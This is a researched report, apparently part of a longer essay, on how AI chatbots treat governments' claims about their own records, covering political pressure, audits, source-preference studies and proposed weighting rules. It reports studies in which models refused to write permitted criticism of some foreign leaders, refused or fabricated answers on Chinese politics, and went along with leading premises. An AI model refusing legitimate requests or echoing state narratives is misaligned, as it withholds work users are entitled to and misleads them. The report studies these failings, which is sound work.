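A model that met the truth-seeking condition would often have to contradict the government. Nine days after signing the order, for example, Trump called the official job figures rigged, and a truthful model would have to say there was no evidence of that. But the official who decides whether a model complies works for an agency that answers to the president, and a developer that loses a contract may also have to pay to replace its model.

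The White House budget office reduced that danger somewhat in its December 2025 guidance. The guidance mainly requires agencies to obtain documents from developers, such as a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and to give users a way to report answers that break the conditions. It does not prescribe answers to particular questions. Developers can probably comply without changing their models' answers about the government's record, though a cautious company might soften a few.

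American officials have also pressured companies by means other than procurement. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, a Republican, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents for opposing antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly refused to rank the presidents. Such a ranking is largely a matter of opinion, but a developer could easily conclude that it is safer not to judge a president's record.

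India's government reacted similarly in February 2024, after a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and it replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. A junior minister said the answer broke Indian law. The government then advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped that requirement two weeks later. Google said Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics.

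In March 2024 Google announced that Gemini would not answer questions about elections in India. It had already planned restrictions for elections elsewhere, so the minister's complaint may not have been the reason. Informal pressure is harder to study than a written rule, because a company that gives in can describe the change as ordinary caution.

### ChatGPT for particular countries

Some governments want their own version of a leading chatbot. The news site Semafor reported in early 2026 that OpenAI was discussing a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the president's brother. The chatbot would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. The UAE punishes criticism of its rulers, so any restrictions could easily affect what users learn about the government's record.

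OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) states that localisation may affect ChatGPT's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT will show the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also identify anything OpenAI has added. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

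In July 2024 a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced 43 people to life in prison. Prosecutors treated the case as terrorism, while human rights organisations called it punishment for peaceful dissent. Under the pledge, a localised ChatGPT could explain the case in Emirati Arabic but would have to include both the charges and the criticism. If Emirati law banned the criticism, ChatGPT would have to tell the user that it had removed criticism of the trial to comply with the law.

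That notice protects readers because it turns a hidden omission into something closer to an open refusal. A reader who learns that the law forbids criticism of a trial has learned something about the government, and can look elsewhere for the missing criticism. A state that wants its own account believed would therefore have good reason to object to the notice. OpenAI doesn't say what it would do if a law banned the notice as well. It could withdraw from the country or break its promise, and withdrawal would be expensive for a company that had already built a national service.

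The pledge gives less protection against refusals made for reasons other than law. Under the Model Spec's red lines, the principles that OpenAI promises to uphold across its products, localisation of ChatGPT cannot override any rule above the level of a guideline. In the 2025 edition, the rule on keeping an objective point of view ranked above that level, but the rule that no topic is off limits, which includes the Tiananmen example, was a guideline. OpenAI also wants localised systems to reflect "cultural norms and values". A national version that politely avoided discussing the royal family might therefore have broken neither the red line nor, on a narrow reading, the promise about facts. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in October 2026.

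The pledge also covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encouraged developers who build on its models to follow the same principles but did not require them to. If G42 or a ministry ran the chatbot under its own name, the promises about facts and about marking omissions would not automatically apply.

Outsiders could test the pledge fairly easily by asking the local and global versions the same questions about the UAE's courts, prisons and wars, in the same language, and comparing which facts appear in each. Any difference in substance would break the pledge unless the local version disclosed it. The test would not detect a change that OpenAI made to both versions.

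### Refusals to criticise foreign leaders

Chatbots also hold back in countries where no law requires it. In July 2026 the Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers gave the models seven kinds of request in English, as a user in Australia. These included requests for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The researchers varied the country whose authorities the text would criticise.

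| Models criticised the authorities more readily | Models criticised the authorities less readily |
|---|---|
| Chile, Japan, Taiwan, United Kingdom, United States | Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey |

Claude wrote a pamphlet against President Trump and another against King Charles III, but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Caution about royalty can't explain why it treated the two kings differently, since both are hereditary heads of state. The obvious difference is that Thailand imprisons people for insulting its king, but that law shouldn't matter to a user in Australia.

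These refusals are hard to reconcile with what the developers say they want. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic never regards an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and they warn against refusing whenever in doubt. They also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. OpenAI's 2025 rules even required a model to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader if a user asked, so refusing to criticise a living autocrat would have been an odd exception.

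The Oversight Board could not determine why the models refused. It suggested bias from the training data and companies' concern about risk and liability. Models absorb favourable wording from state media in local languages, but this does not fully explain the refusals, because every request was in English. A model might instead have learned from English news reports that criticising Thailand's king is dangerous, and applied that lesson to people who face no danger. Researchers could test this by telling the model where the user lives and checking whether the refusals change.

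The study measured whether models would write criticism, not whether they described a government's record accurately. A model that won't write a pamphlet about the Saudi crown prince may still say that American intelligence agencies concluded he had approved the operation against the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Seven requests are also a small sample of what people ask. Meta funds the board and its own model was among the ten, though it is unclear which way that would bias the result. The comparison between countries is still useful because each model received the same requests with only the target changed.

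### Tests of Chinese models

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton repeatedly asked four Chinese models and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less and made more mistakes than the others. DeepSeek's rate of inaccurate answers was 22%, and no non-Chinese model's rate exceeded 10%.

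One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. Liu was a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody. China's government called him a criminal, so the model wasn't repeating the official account. The developer may have removed so much text about Liu from the training data that the model guessed, or the model may have learned to avoid the subject and produced nonsense. Either way, the answer would mislead a user who didn't know who Liu was.

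Pan and Xu tried to separate political control from other explanations. Chinese models differed less from other models on less sensitive questions, which suggests that they weren't simply worse. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter most. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. That points towards choices Chinese developers made in filtering the data or post-training, although the study can't show which. Most of the models tested are now several generations old.

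Post-training can remove much of this behaviour, which suggests that it also caused much of it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model. Perplexity listed about 300 subjects that China censors, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. By Perplexity's account, the new version answered questions that the original had avoided, with little loss of ability on other tasks. Perplexity had an interest in reporting success. It also supplied the new answers itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model already contained all the information in them.

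The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. Repetition is the most harmful of the three behaviours, and counting refusals does not detect it. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

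CAISI is not neutral, because the White House instructed it in the July 2025 AI plan to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and its parent department promotes American AI exports. Its finding is credible mainly because Pan and Xu, who don't work for the government, found the same tendency with different questions. "Four times as many" doesn't give the absolute rates, which could be 1% and 4% or 20% and 80%. The test also covered only Chinese official narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat the US government's.

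### Favouring the home country

In a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Herbert Chang and colleagues looked for favouritism in models from different countries. They asked four leading models to rate world leaders, then tested whether the models accepted false statements about those leaders. DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly, so a model's country of origin did not fully predict which leaders it rated highly.

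More importantly, the models' favouritism towards a leader carried over more strongly into belief in flattering falsehoods than into disbelief of damaging ones. Official self-reports are mostly flattering, so a model with this bias could discuss a scandal accurately and still accept an invented achievement. Auditors who asked only about massacres and prisons would miss this bias. They would also need to ask about growth rates, vaccination campaigns and falling crime, and to include false claims of success by the governments of the countries where the models were made.

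## Which sources a chatbot finds and which it believes

A chatbot that can search the web can use sources beyond its training data, so someone who asks about a prisoner's death may get an answer based on pages published that morning. How closely the answer follows the official account depends on which pages the search returns and how the model uses them.

Searching and reading need separate tests because they need different fixes. In an invented example, a search returns only a ministry's own pages for 30% of questions about its record and a mixture of sources for the rest. The model repeats the ministry's claims as fact in 80% of answers based only on ministry pages and 10% of those based on a mixture, for an overall rate of 31%. A better search engine that halved the share of questions returning only ministry pages would lower the overall rate to 20.5%. Halving the 10% rate for mixed sources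 instead would lower it only to 27.5%.

### Persian questions about Iran

Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes an audit that tested the search and the model separately. Gazzetta, a media research group, ran it on 14 August 2026 with Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. They used 36 prompts in Persian and 12 in English on six subjects, including Iran's 2022 protests, its nuclear programme and its hijab rules. Some prompts were neutral, some used the government's or the opposition's vocabulary, and some asked whether a claim was true.

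In one arm of the study, five models each used their own company's search. In the other, those five and two more used the same index, from the American company Exa. Each model answered every prompt twice per arm, which gave 1,152 answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. An answer got 1 if it followed the Iranian state's narrative, 2 if it was balanced and 3 if it challenged the narrative.

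| | Own search | Shared index |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 7 |
| Range of average scores | 2.42 to 2.61 | 2.42 to 2.50 |
| Largest effect of loaded wording | 1.08 points | 1.5 points |
| Citations to outlets that foreign governments fund | 7% to 10% | 31% to 33% |
| Overlap in cited sites when a prompt was repeated | 13% to 31% | 78% to 88% |

The models' averages nearly converged once they shared an index, so Gazzetta concludes that the search layer explains much of the apparent difference between models. That is fair for the averages, but the effect of loaded wording still varied threefold between models on the shared index. For example, a model that scored 1.5 on prompts in the state's vocabulary and 3 on prompts in the opposition's would have the same average as one that scored 2 and 2.5, but wording would affect its score three times as much.

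Only 88 answers, or 7.6%, followed the state's narrative. Of these, 63 were replies to leading prompts in the state's vocabulary, such as a request to explain how Iran's enemies had exploited an event. If a sixth of all prompts were leading, as in the Persian set, about a third of the answers to them followed the state's narrative. Wording probably matters more on the shared index because a search for official phrases tends to find official pages. People who already describe an event in a government's terms are therefore the most likely to get its account.

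The scores measure distance from the state's narrative, not accuracy, so a model could get a 3 for rejecting a true statement by an Iranian ministry.

About a third of the citations on the shared index went to outlets that foreign governments fund, such as BBC Persian, which had 686, and the American-funded Radio Farda. Less than 16% went to sources linked to the Iranian state, including the domestic press it licenses. The foreign-funded outlets are independent of Iran's government, so they can be good sources on how its police treated protesters. They are less obviously neutral on the nuclear programme, because the governments that fund them are parties to the dispute. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary may not realise how much of it comes from one side's broadcasters.

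Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web for 21% of the Persian prompts, compared with 54% of the same prompts in English. It answered the rest from training data, in which state media can be prominent for smaller languages. A user who has turned on web search can't easily tell whether the chatbot used it.

The audit replaced two reports from January and April 2026, which Gazzetta withdrew. For those reports, the researchers had sent their prompts through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and left its search setting on the default. They later learned that OpenRouter had used Exa, an American search index, for DeepSeek and Mistral without telling them. They had therefore attributed patterns in Exa's results to a Chinese and a French model. In the withdrawn version, 7.3% of answers followed the state's narrative, almost the same share as in the audit.

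The new version still has weaknesses. It covers one day, and between 4% and 21% of prompts got a different score on the second run, so small gaps between models may be due to chance. A Claude model judged Claude's answers along with the others, and no human checked its scores. Factnameh, a partner in the study, was cited in 55 answers, though Gazzetta disclosed this and drew no conclusions from those citations.

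### Government websites among the citations

Google's AI summaries seem to link to government websites more often than its ordinary results. The Pew Research Center studied Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 6% of the links in AI summaries went to government websites, compared with 2% in standard results. Many of those pages were probably about taxes, passports or health, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people got a government's account of its own conduct.

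Gazzetta's data are more directly relevant, although they cover only one country. Iran's Ministry of Information and Communications Technology was among the most-cited sources on the shared index, with 111 citations, or at least 2% of the total. The ministry has a stake in internet governance, which was one of the six subjects. When the models used their own search, sources linked to the Iranian state made up about 9% of Claude's citations and almost none of GPT's or Gemini's.

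Claude mostly cited Iranian state documents to rebut them, so a count of citations is a poor measure of deference. An earlier audit of Russian disinformation, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), similarly found that 8% of chatbots' answers referred to disinformation sites linked to the Kremlin, but most of those answers flagged the sources, and only 5% of all answers repeated the disinformation. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported that researchers had found mainstream chatbots still citing outlets under European Union sanctions.

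A citation may not support the sentence it follows. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Google replied that its summaries sometimes combine several pages. A reader who sees a ministry's name beside a number still has to open the page to check whether the ministry published it.

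### Invented sources and neutral facts

To test how a model treats sources, researchers have to control what it is shown. *Whose Facts Win?* used fictional people, buildings and events, so that models couldn't rely on anything they had already learned about them. Each of the 13 models, all free to download, was given two tables that differed in only one detail. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 1986 and the other as August 1987, and the model had to choose between them.

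The researchers asked each question without naming any source, and then again with a label on each table. One label might be the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and the other a social media user with a random name. For answer A:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

If a model gives the registry's date a probability of 50% without labels and 65% with them, its source preference for the registry over the user is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes the effect of any preference the model has for a particular date. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. They averaged the results over 7,440 pairs.

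Eleven of the 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to social media users and named private individuals. When the researchers combined the 13 rankings with a voting method, governments came first, newspapers second and individuals last. The order stayed the same when they reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

The experiment used facts such as a person's eye colour, a company's headquarters or the capacity of a hall, none of which was a government's claim about its own conduct. A civil registry keeps records of birth dates and has no reason to lie about them, so its statement is strong evidence, and a model is right to prefer it to an anonymous account. Preferring the official source would be a mistake if an interior ministry and a prisoner's sister disagreed about how the prisoner died. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would make that mistake, but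 researchers could easily find out by filling the same tables with causes of death in custody.

Repetition had a much less defensible effect. The researchers set a government's table against social media users in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences moved.

| Shown against the government's table | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 34 points |
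| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30 points |
| One table that names two users | 6 points |

Every model switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even when both copies came from one person. The models still preferred the government's version when a single table named two users. Repeated text therefore influenced them much more than the number of people who vouched for it. People make a similar error. In an experiment by Yousif and colleagues, Americans were almost as impressed by one expert quoted four times as by four experts.

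A government that can get its wording onto many websites could exploit this weakness, and so could a campaign against that government. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training worked better. When the researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repeated tables, and also told it to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by almost 80%. But the model's preference for governments over social media users rose from 3.4 points to 9.1, so developers using this method would need to check that it hadn't increased deference.

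The experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first or explain any uncertainty. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, although the tables offered little basis for a choice. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters.

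### The names of real outlets

A model also draws on what it has learned about real publishers' reputations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six companies for preferences between sources. One experiment used 3,855 news events, each covered by three articles, one from a left-leaning, one from a centrist and one from a right-leaning American outlet. The models had to pick the article that best met journalistic standards. The researchers then swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles.

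Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they picked a right-leaning article more often when it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Smaller models had weaker preferences, perhaps because they had learned less about the outlets.

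A source's reputation is a useful guide if it is weighed by subject, and the models sometimes did this. They chose a paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when it was about medicine, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. Their choices among news outlets, which cover all subjects, varied less by subject. Models need to judge official sources by subject too, but Khan and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

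Developers can't rely on a model's own account of which sources it trusts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, models that stated a clear preference acted against it in 38 of 195 comparisons. Khan and colleagues also found that stated and actual rankings could differ widely, and recommended testing models in conditions close to real use.

### Speakers with a motive

A general ranking of sources doesn't account for a speaker's interest in a particular claim. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for paying attention to such interests. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes it as using beliefs about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to decide how much the speaker's words should change one's mind. People do this readily. For example, *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it was privately funded.

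In 2025, Addison Wu and colleagues tested language models for vigilance, meaning how well they take a speaker's motives into account. In short scenarios adapted from psychology experiments, the models discounted advice from biased speakers much as people do. With real sponsored adverts from the web, the models' judgements were much further from what a rational listener would conclude, partly because other details in the adverts distracted them. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgements considerably closer.

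A ministry's press release is more like the adverts than the scenarios. It mixes the claim with names, dates and quotations, and it doesn't mention that the minister could lose his job if the claim is false. The experiment therefore suggests that a chatbot may have learned that governments play down abuse and still fail to apply this when it reads a particular statement. However, this is an inference from commercial adverts, and chatbots might discount a government's claims more than a shop's.

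*Beyond Skepticism* argues that sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, can also come from a lack of vigilance. In this view, training rewards models for satisfying the user and neglects why people say what they say. Something similar may contribute to Gazzetta's results on loaded wording, because a model that goes along with a question's premise will repeat an official claim that the user has already accepted.

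### Pages that contradict each other

When a search returns both a ministry's account and an NGO's, a good answer should say that they conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how often models do so. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the answer into separate factual claims.
2. Check each claim against every retrieved document, and mark whether the document supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
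3. Calculate the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.

Researchers gave three models contradictory documents on 100 contentious topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. About half of the claims in the reports conflicted with at least one of the documents. A lower share is better, because a claim that acknowledges both sides counts as supported by both. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out disagreements lowered the share from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini and raised it from 54% to 56% for Qwen3.

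These figures may understate how well the instructions worked. If a model writes that the ministry reports a heart attack and the family reports a beating, a reader would see a balanced answer, but the method can split the sentence into two claims and count each as one-sided. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the small gains.

Telling a model exactly where its sources conflicted and asking it to answer again was more useful, raising the accuracy of four models by between one and four percentage points on a test of common misconceptions. It also caused some new errors. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it. Showing a model more sources helps only if it can tell which are right, as Li and colleagues also found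 when they gave models state media from both sides of territorial disputes.

### Tests with false claims from Russia, China and Iran

The experiments so far examine parts of a chatbot, but in July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested finished products. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and its own fact-checks of them. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They asked the six most widely used chatbots in the United States all 30 questions in English, and every chatbot had web access.

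The chatbots rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a rejection only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was wrong.

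Some answers included both the error and a warning. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video about wounded Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, faked to look like the work of the French magazine Le Point. Meta AI wrote that the claim came from Le Point and began to explain what the magazine had reported. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The false attribution probably made the story more convincing. Khan and colleagues had warned that propagandists could exploit models' trust in familiar names.

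NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries rejected the false story most of the time. Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them did not clearly reject it. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

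Chatbots repeat false claims more often in some languages than in English. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools for NewsGuard with ten false claims that favour China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language.

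Chinese chatbots did even worse in a later NewsGuard audit. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven of them failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so 53% overstates how often they would mislead someone.

Estonia's benchmark tests models without search. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) attributes it to the government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute. It ranks dozens of models on how well they resist narratives Russia promotes. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, and experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated the grading.

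| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model from 2024 | 73.1 |

The best model from 2024 would have been in the bottom third of those from 2026, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*. The improvement over two years is probably real, but the ranking at the top is less certain, because a Claude model graded the answers and Claude models came first. Models from Nvidia and Alibaba were close behind, so favouritism can't have been very strong. Estonia is also an interested party in any argument with Russia, so a benchmark its government sponsors could mark down an answer for stating Russia's position fairly, or reward one for stating Estonia's as fact.

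### Why whole chatbots look better than the laboratory results

A model can abandon its preferred source because a stranger's table appears twice, yet chatbots with similar technology reject most Russian propaganda. One reason for the difference is that the laboratory questions had no right answer. The two dates of birth were equally plausible, so the model had only the labels and the repetition to go on. A chatbot that looks into the shelling of a monastery can find photographs, eyewitness reports and news coverage, and can also use information about the war from its training.

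Search also tends to help with well-known falsehoods. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories in NPR's test, and English-language journalists had probably covered many of them. Repetition may then help the chatbot get a story right, because more pages debunk it than spread it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate information when dubious sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. That is much more likely to be the case with a local official's denial of a beating than with a story the Kremlin has promoted around the world. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

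The commercial chatbots are newer than most of the models in the laboratory studies, and they can write several paragraphs instead of answering with a single letter, which gives them room to question a source. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. It had identified the source and looked for independent evidence, much as Wu and colleagues' prompts encouraged models to do.

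The scores also look good because NPR, NewsGuard and the Estonian institute tested chatbots only on claims they had already judged to be false or propaganda. A chatbot that dismissed everything the Russian government said would do very well on such tests, but it would also reject the government's accurate statements. Many of the claims also weren't governments' accounts of their own conduct. Russia was denying its own conduct in the monastery story, but the story about Ukrainian soldiers in France was an accusation against others.

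A better test of deference would mix true and false statements by governments about their own records, including routine statistics, admissions and denials that later proved correct. With 50 true statements and 50 false ones, a chatbot that rejected them all would get 50 right, the same as one that accepted them all. A chatbot would have to weigh the evidence to do much better.

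## Whether one rule of deference can treat all governments alike

A chatbot that weighs evidence will accept some governments' claims more often than others', because only some governments publish figures that outsiders can check. A government whose claims it often doubts may call this bias. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what neutrality means.

### Three meanings of neutral

Neutrality can mean using the same wording for every government. A chatbot would then write "according to the government" before Norway's count of births and before Argentina's false inflation rate for 2010. Anyone could check whether the chatbot did this, but the phrase would cast the same slight doubt on a sound figure as on an invented one.

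Neutrality can also mean treating similar evidence the same way. If two interior ministries deny torture, have the same motive to deny it, and both refuse to admit inspectors, a chatbot should believe their denials equally. If one ministry admits inspectors and the inspectors find no evidence of torture, the chatbot should believe that ministry's denial more.

Neutrality can also mean equal results, with a chatbot accepting the same share of every government's claims. A chatbot can treat like evidence alike and still fail this standard. Suppose country A opens 80 of its 100 official figures to outside auditors and country B opens 20. A chatbot that states the auditable figures as fact and attributes the rest to the government will state 80 of A's figures as fact and 20 of B's. To equalise the results, it would have to state as fact 60 of B's figures that outsiders can't check, or stop doing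 so for 60 of A's auditable figures.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, draw a similar distinction. Bias can be the gap between a model's picture of the world and either the real world or an ideal one in which all groups come out equal. Research on bias against people mostly uses the ideal, because people deserve equal treatment whatever group they belong to. Choi and colleagues argue that countries have a weaker moral claim to equal treatment, so they compare the model's picture with each country's actual behaviour. Actual behaviour is the better standard for official claims, since no government has a right to be believed. But using it requires knowing the government's actual record, which is often in dispute.

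Political philosophers reached a related conclusion about states and their citizens. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's argument that a state can't be neutral in procedure, aim and effect all at once, and should give up neutrality of effect. Joseph Raz added that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

Under another definition, from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), an answer is neutral if people on opposing sides both approve of it. This works for disputes about values, such as whether to move police funding to social services, but it works badly for factual disputes. If guards beat a prisoner to death, the government's supporters may never approve of an accurate answer about the death.

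### Five candidate rules

Many official claims are numbers, and a chatbot can often combine the official figure with an outside estimate:

answer = w × official figure + (1 − w) × outside estimate

Here w is the weight given to the government's own account, from 0 to 1. The following rules differ mostly in how they set w.

1. **Accept unless refuted.** Give the official account as fact (w = 1) until an independent source shows that it is false.
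2. **Discount by index.** Set w equal to the country's score on an index of press freedom or democracy. If two governments contradict each other, believe the one with the higher score.
3. **Distrust all equally.** Set w at the same low level for every government, say 0.1.
4. **Attribute everything.** Report each claim with the name of whoever made it, and don't weigh any of them.
5. **Judge each claim.** Set w separately for each claim using five criteria, and correct the official figure first if there is reason to suspect a bias in a known direction.

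| Criterion | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Interest | Does the claim help the government or harm it? |
| Checkability | If the claim were false, could an outsider show it? |
| Independence of the producing office | Can a minister change the result or dismiss the people who produce it? |
| Track record | How often has later evidence confirmed this office's claims of the same kind? |
| Access for outsiders | Can auditors, journalists or investigators reach the site, the records and the witnesses? |

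A neutral rule names no country or type of regime and treats similar evidence the same way. Discounting by index fails this test, because two statistics offices with identical methods and records would get different weights if one worked under a freer government. The other four rules pass, but three of them (accepting, distrusting or attributing everything) also treat different evidence the same way.

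### The rules applied to six cases

The table shows the answers a chatbot would give under each rule. The autocracy is the invented one from the earlier calculation, with reported growth of 8% and an outside estimate of 5%. For the index, the table uses invented scores of 0.2 for the autocracy and 0.1 for Gaza, and a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for India. The American scores, 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025, are real ones from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. The row on police killings uses the 2024 score in place of one for 2015.

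| Case | Accept unless refuted | Discount by index | Distrust all equally | Attribute everything | Judge each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy's growth | 8% | 5.6% | 5.3% | "8% according to the government, 5% according to outsiders" | About 5.5% |
| India's COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 481,000, unless an estimate counts as a refutation | 2.2 to 3.4 million | 4.3 million | "481,000 according to India, 4.7 million excess deaths according to WHO" | Several million |
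| US police killings, 2015 | 523 until the Guardian's count appeared | 660 | 1,030 | "523 according to death certificates, 1,086 according to the Guardian" | About 1,170, perhaps more |
| US jobs, November 2026 | Loss of 6,000 | Gain of 13,000 | Gain of 33,000 | "A loss of 6,000 according to the bureau, a gain of 37,600 according to Revelio Labs" | Loss of about 6,000, subject to revision |
| Violent deaths in Gaza to 5 January 2025 | 49,090 until researchers published higher estimates | 72,600 | 72,600 | "49,090 according to the ministry, 75,200 according to a survey" | Probably about 75,000 |
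| Al-Ahli explosion | Israel was not responsible | Israel was not responsible | Photographs of the crater point to a rocket | "Gaza's ministry blames Israel, and Israel blames Islamic Jihad" | Probably a Palestinian rocket; death toll uncertain |

Accepting official accounts until someone refutes them goes wrong whenever the refutation is late. It also rewards governments for delaying it. India would have gained by holding back its death registrations, and Argentina by fining the economists who collected their own prices. The rule gets al-Ahli right only because it accepts every denial, including China's denial of the Xinjiang camps until the documents leaked. (Gaza's ministry was accusing someone else, so its statement was not an official self-report.)

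Discounting governments' accounts by their index scores does worst on American police killings, because a free country can keep bad records. It turns a loss of jobs into a gain by giving nearly half the weight to a private company's estimate, although that company has data on only part of the labour market. It also reaches the right answer about the al-Ahli hospital for a bad reason. Israel scores far above Gaza on the usual indices, so a chatbot using this rule would have given the same answer if an Israeli bomb had hit the hospital.

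Distrusting all governments equally gives close to the right answer for several of the figures, but these cases overstate how well the rule works, because each had an outside estimate and most national statistics don't. The rule also discards official evidence that counts against a government, such as India's own death registrations or the American-led coalition's admission that it killed 1,437 civilians. And it gives governments less reason to open their records, since doing so earns them no extra trust.

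A chatbot that attributes every claim to a source never states a falsehood in its own voice, but it gives someone who asks about India two numbers, one ten times the other, and no help choosing between them.

The rule of judging each claim is only as reliable as the evidence available at the time. On the night of the al-Ahli explosion, a chatbot following it could have told users only that nobody yet knew. Before 2015, it would probably have trusted American death records too, because a professional statistics office compiles them by a published method. The omissions happen earlier, on forms that coroners fill in. The criteria are better for detecting a motive and an opportunity to lie than for detecting honest mistakes.

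The rule's good results in the table are also weak evidence that it would work on new cases. Researchers have already settled most of the six cases, and anyone who chooses criteria after reading about them will choose criteria that fit them.

### A model answer

Suppose someone asks how many people COVID-19 killed in India in 2020 and 2021. A chatbot that judged each claim might answer:

> The pandemic probably killed several million people in India in 2020 and 2021. The official count is about 481,000, but it missed most of the deaths. India's own registers recorded about 3.1 million more deaths in those two years than they would have if deaths had stayed at their 2019 level. Some of that rise would have happened without the pandemic, but the registers also leave out some deaths. The World Health Organization estimates 4.7 million excess deaths, which include people who died because hospitals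 were full. India's government rejects that estimate because it relies on a statistical model. The government did not publish the registrations for 2021, the worst year, until 2025.

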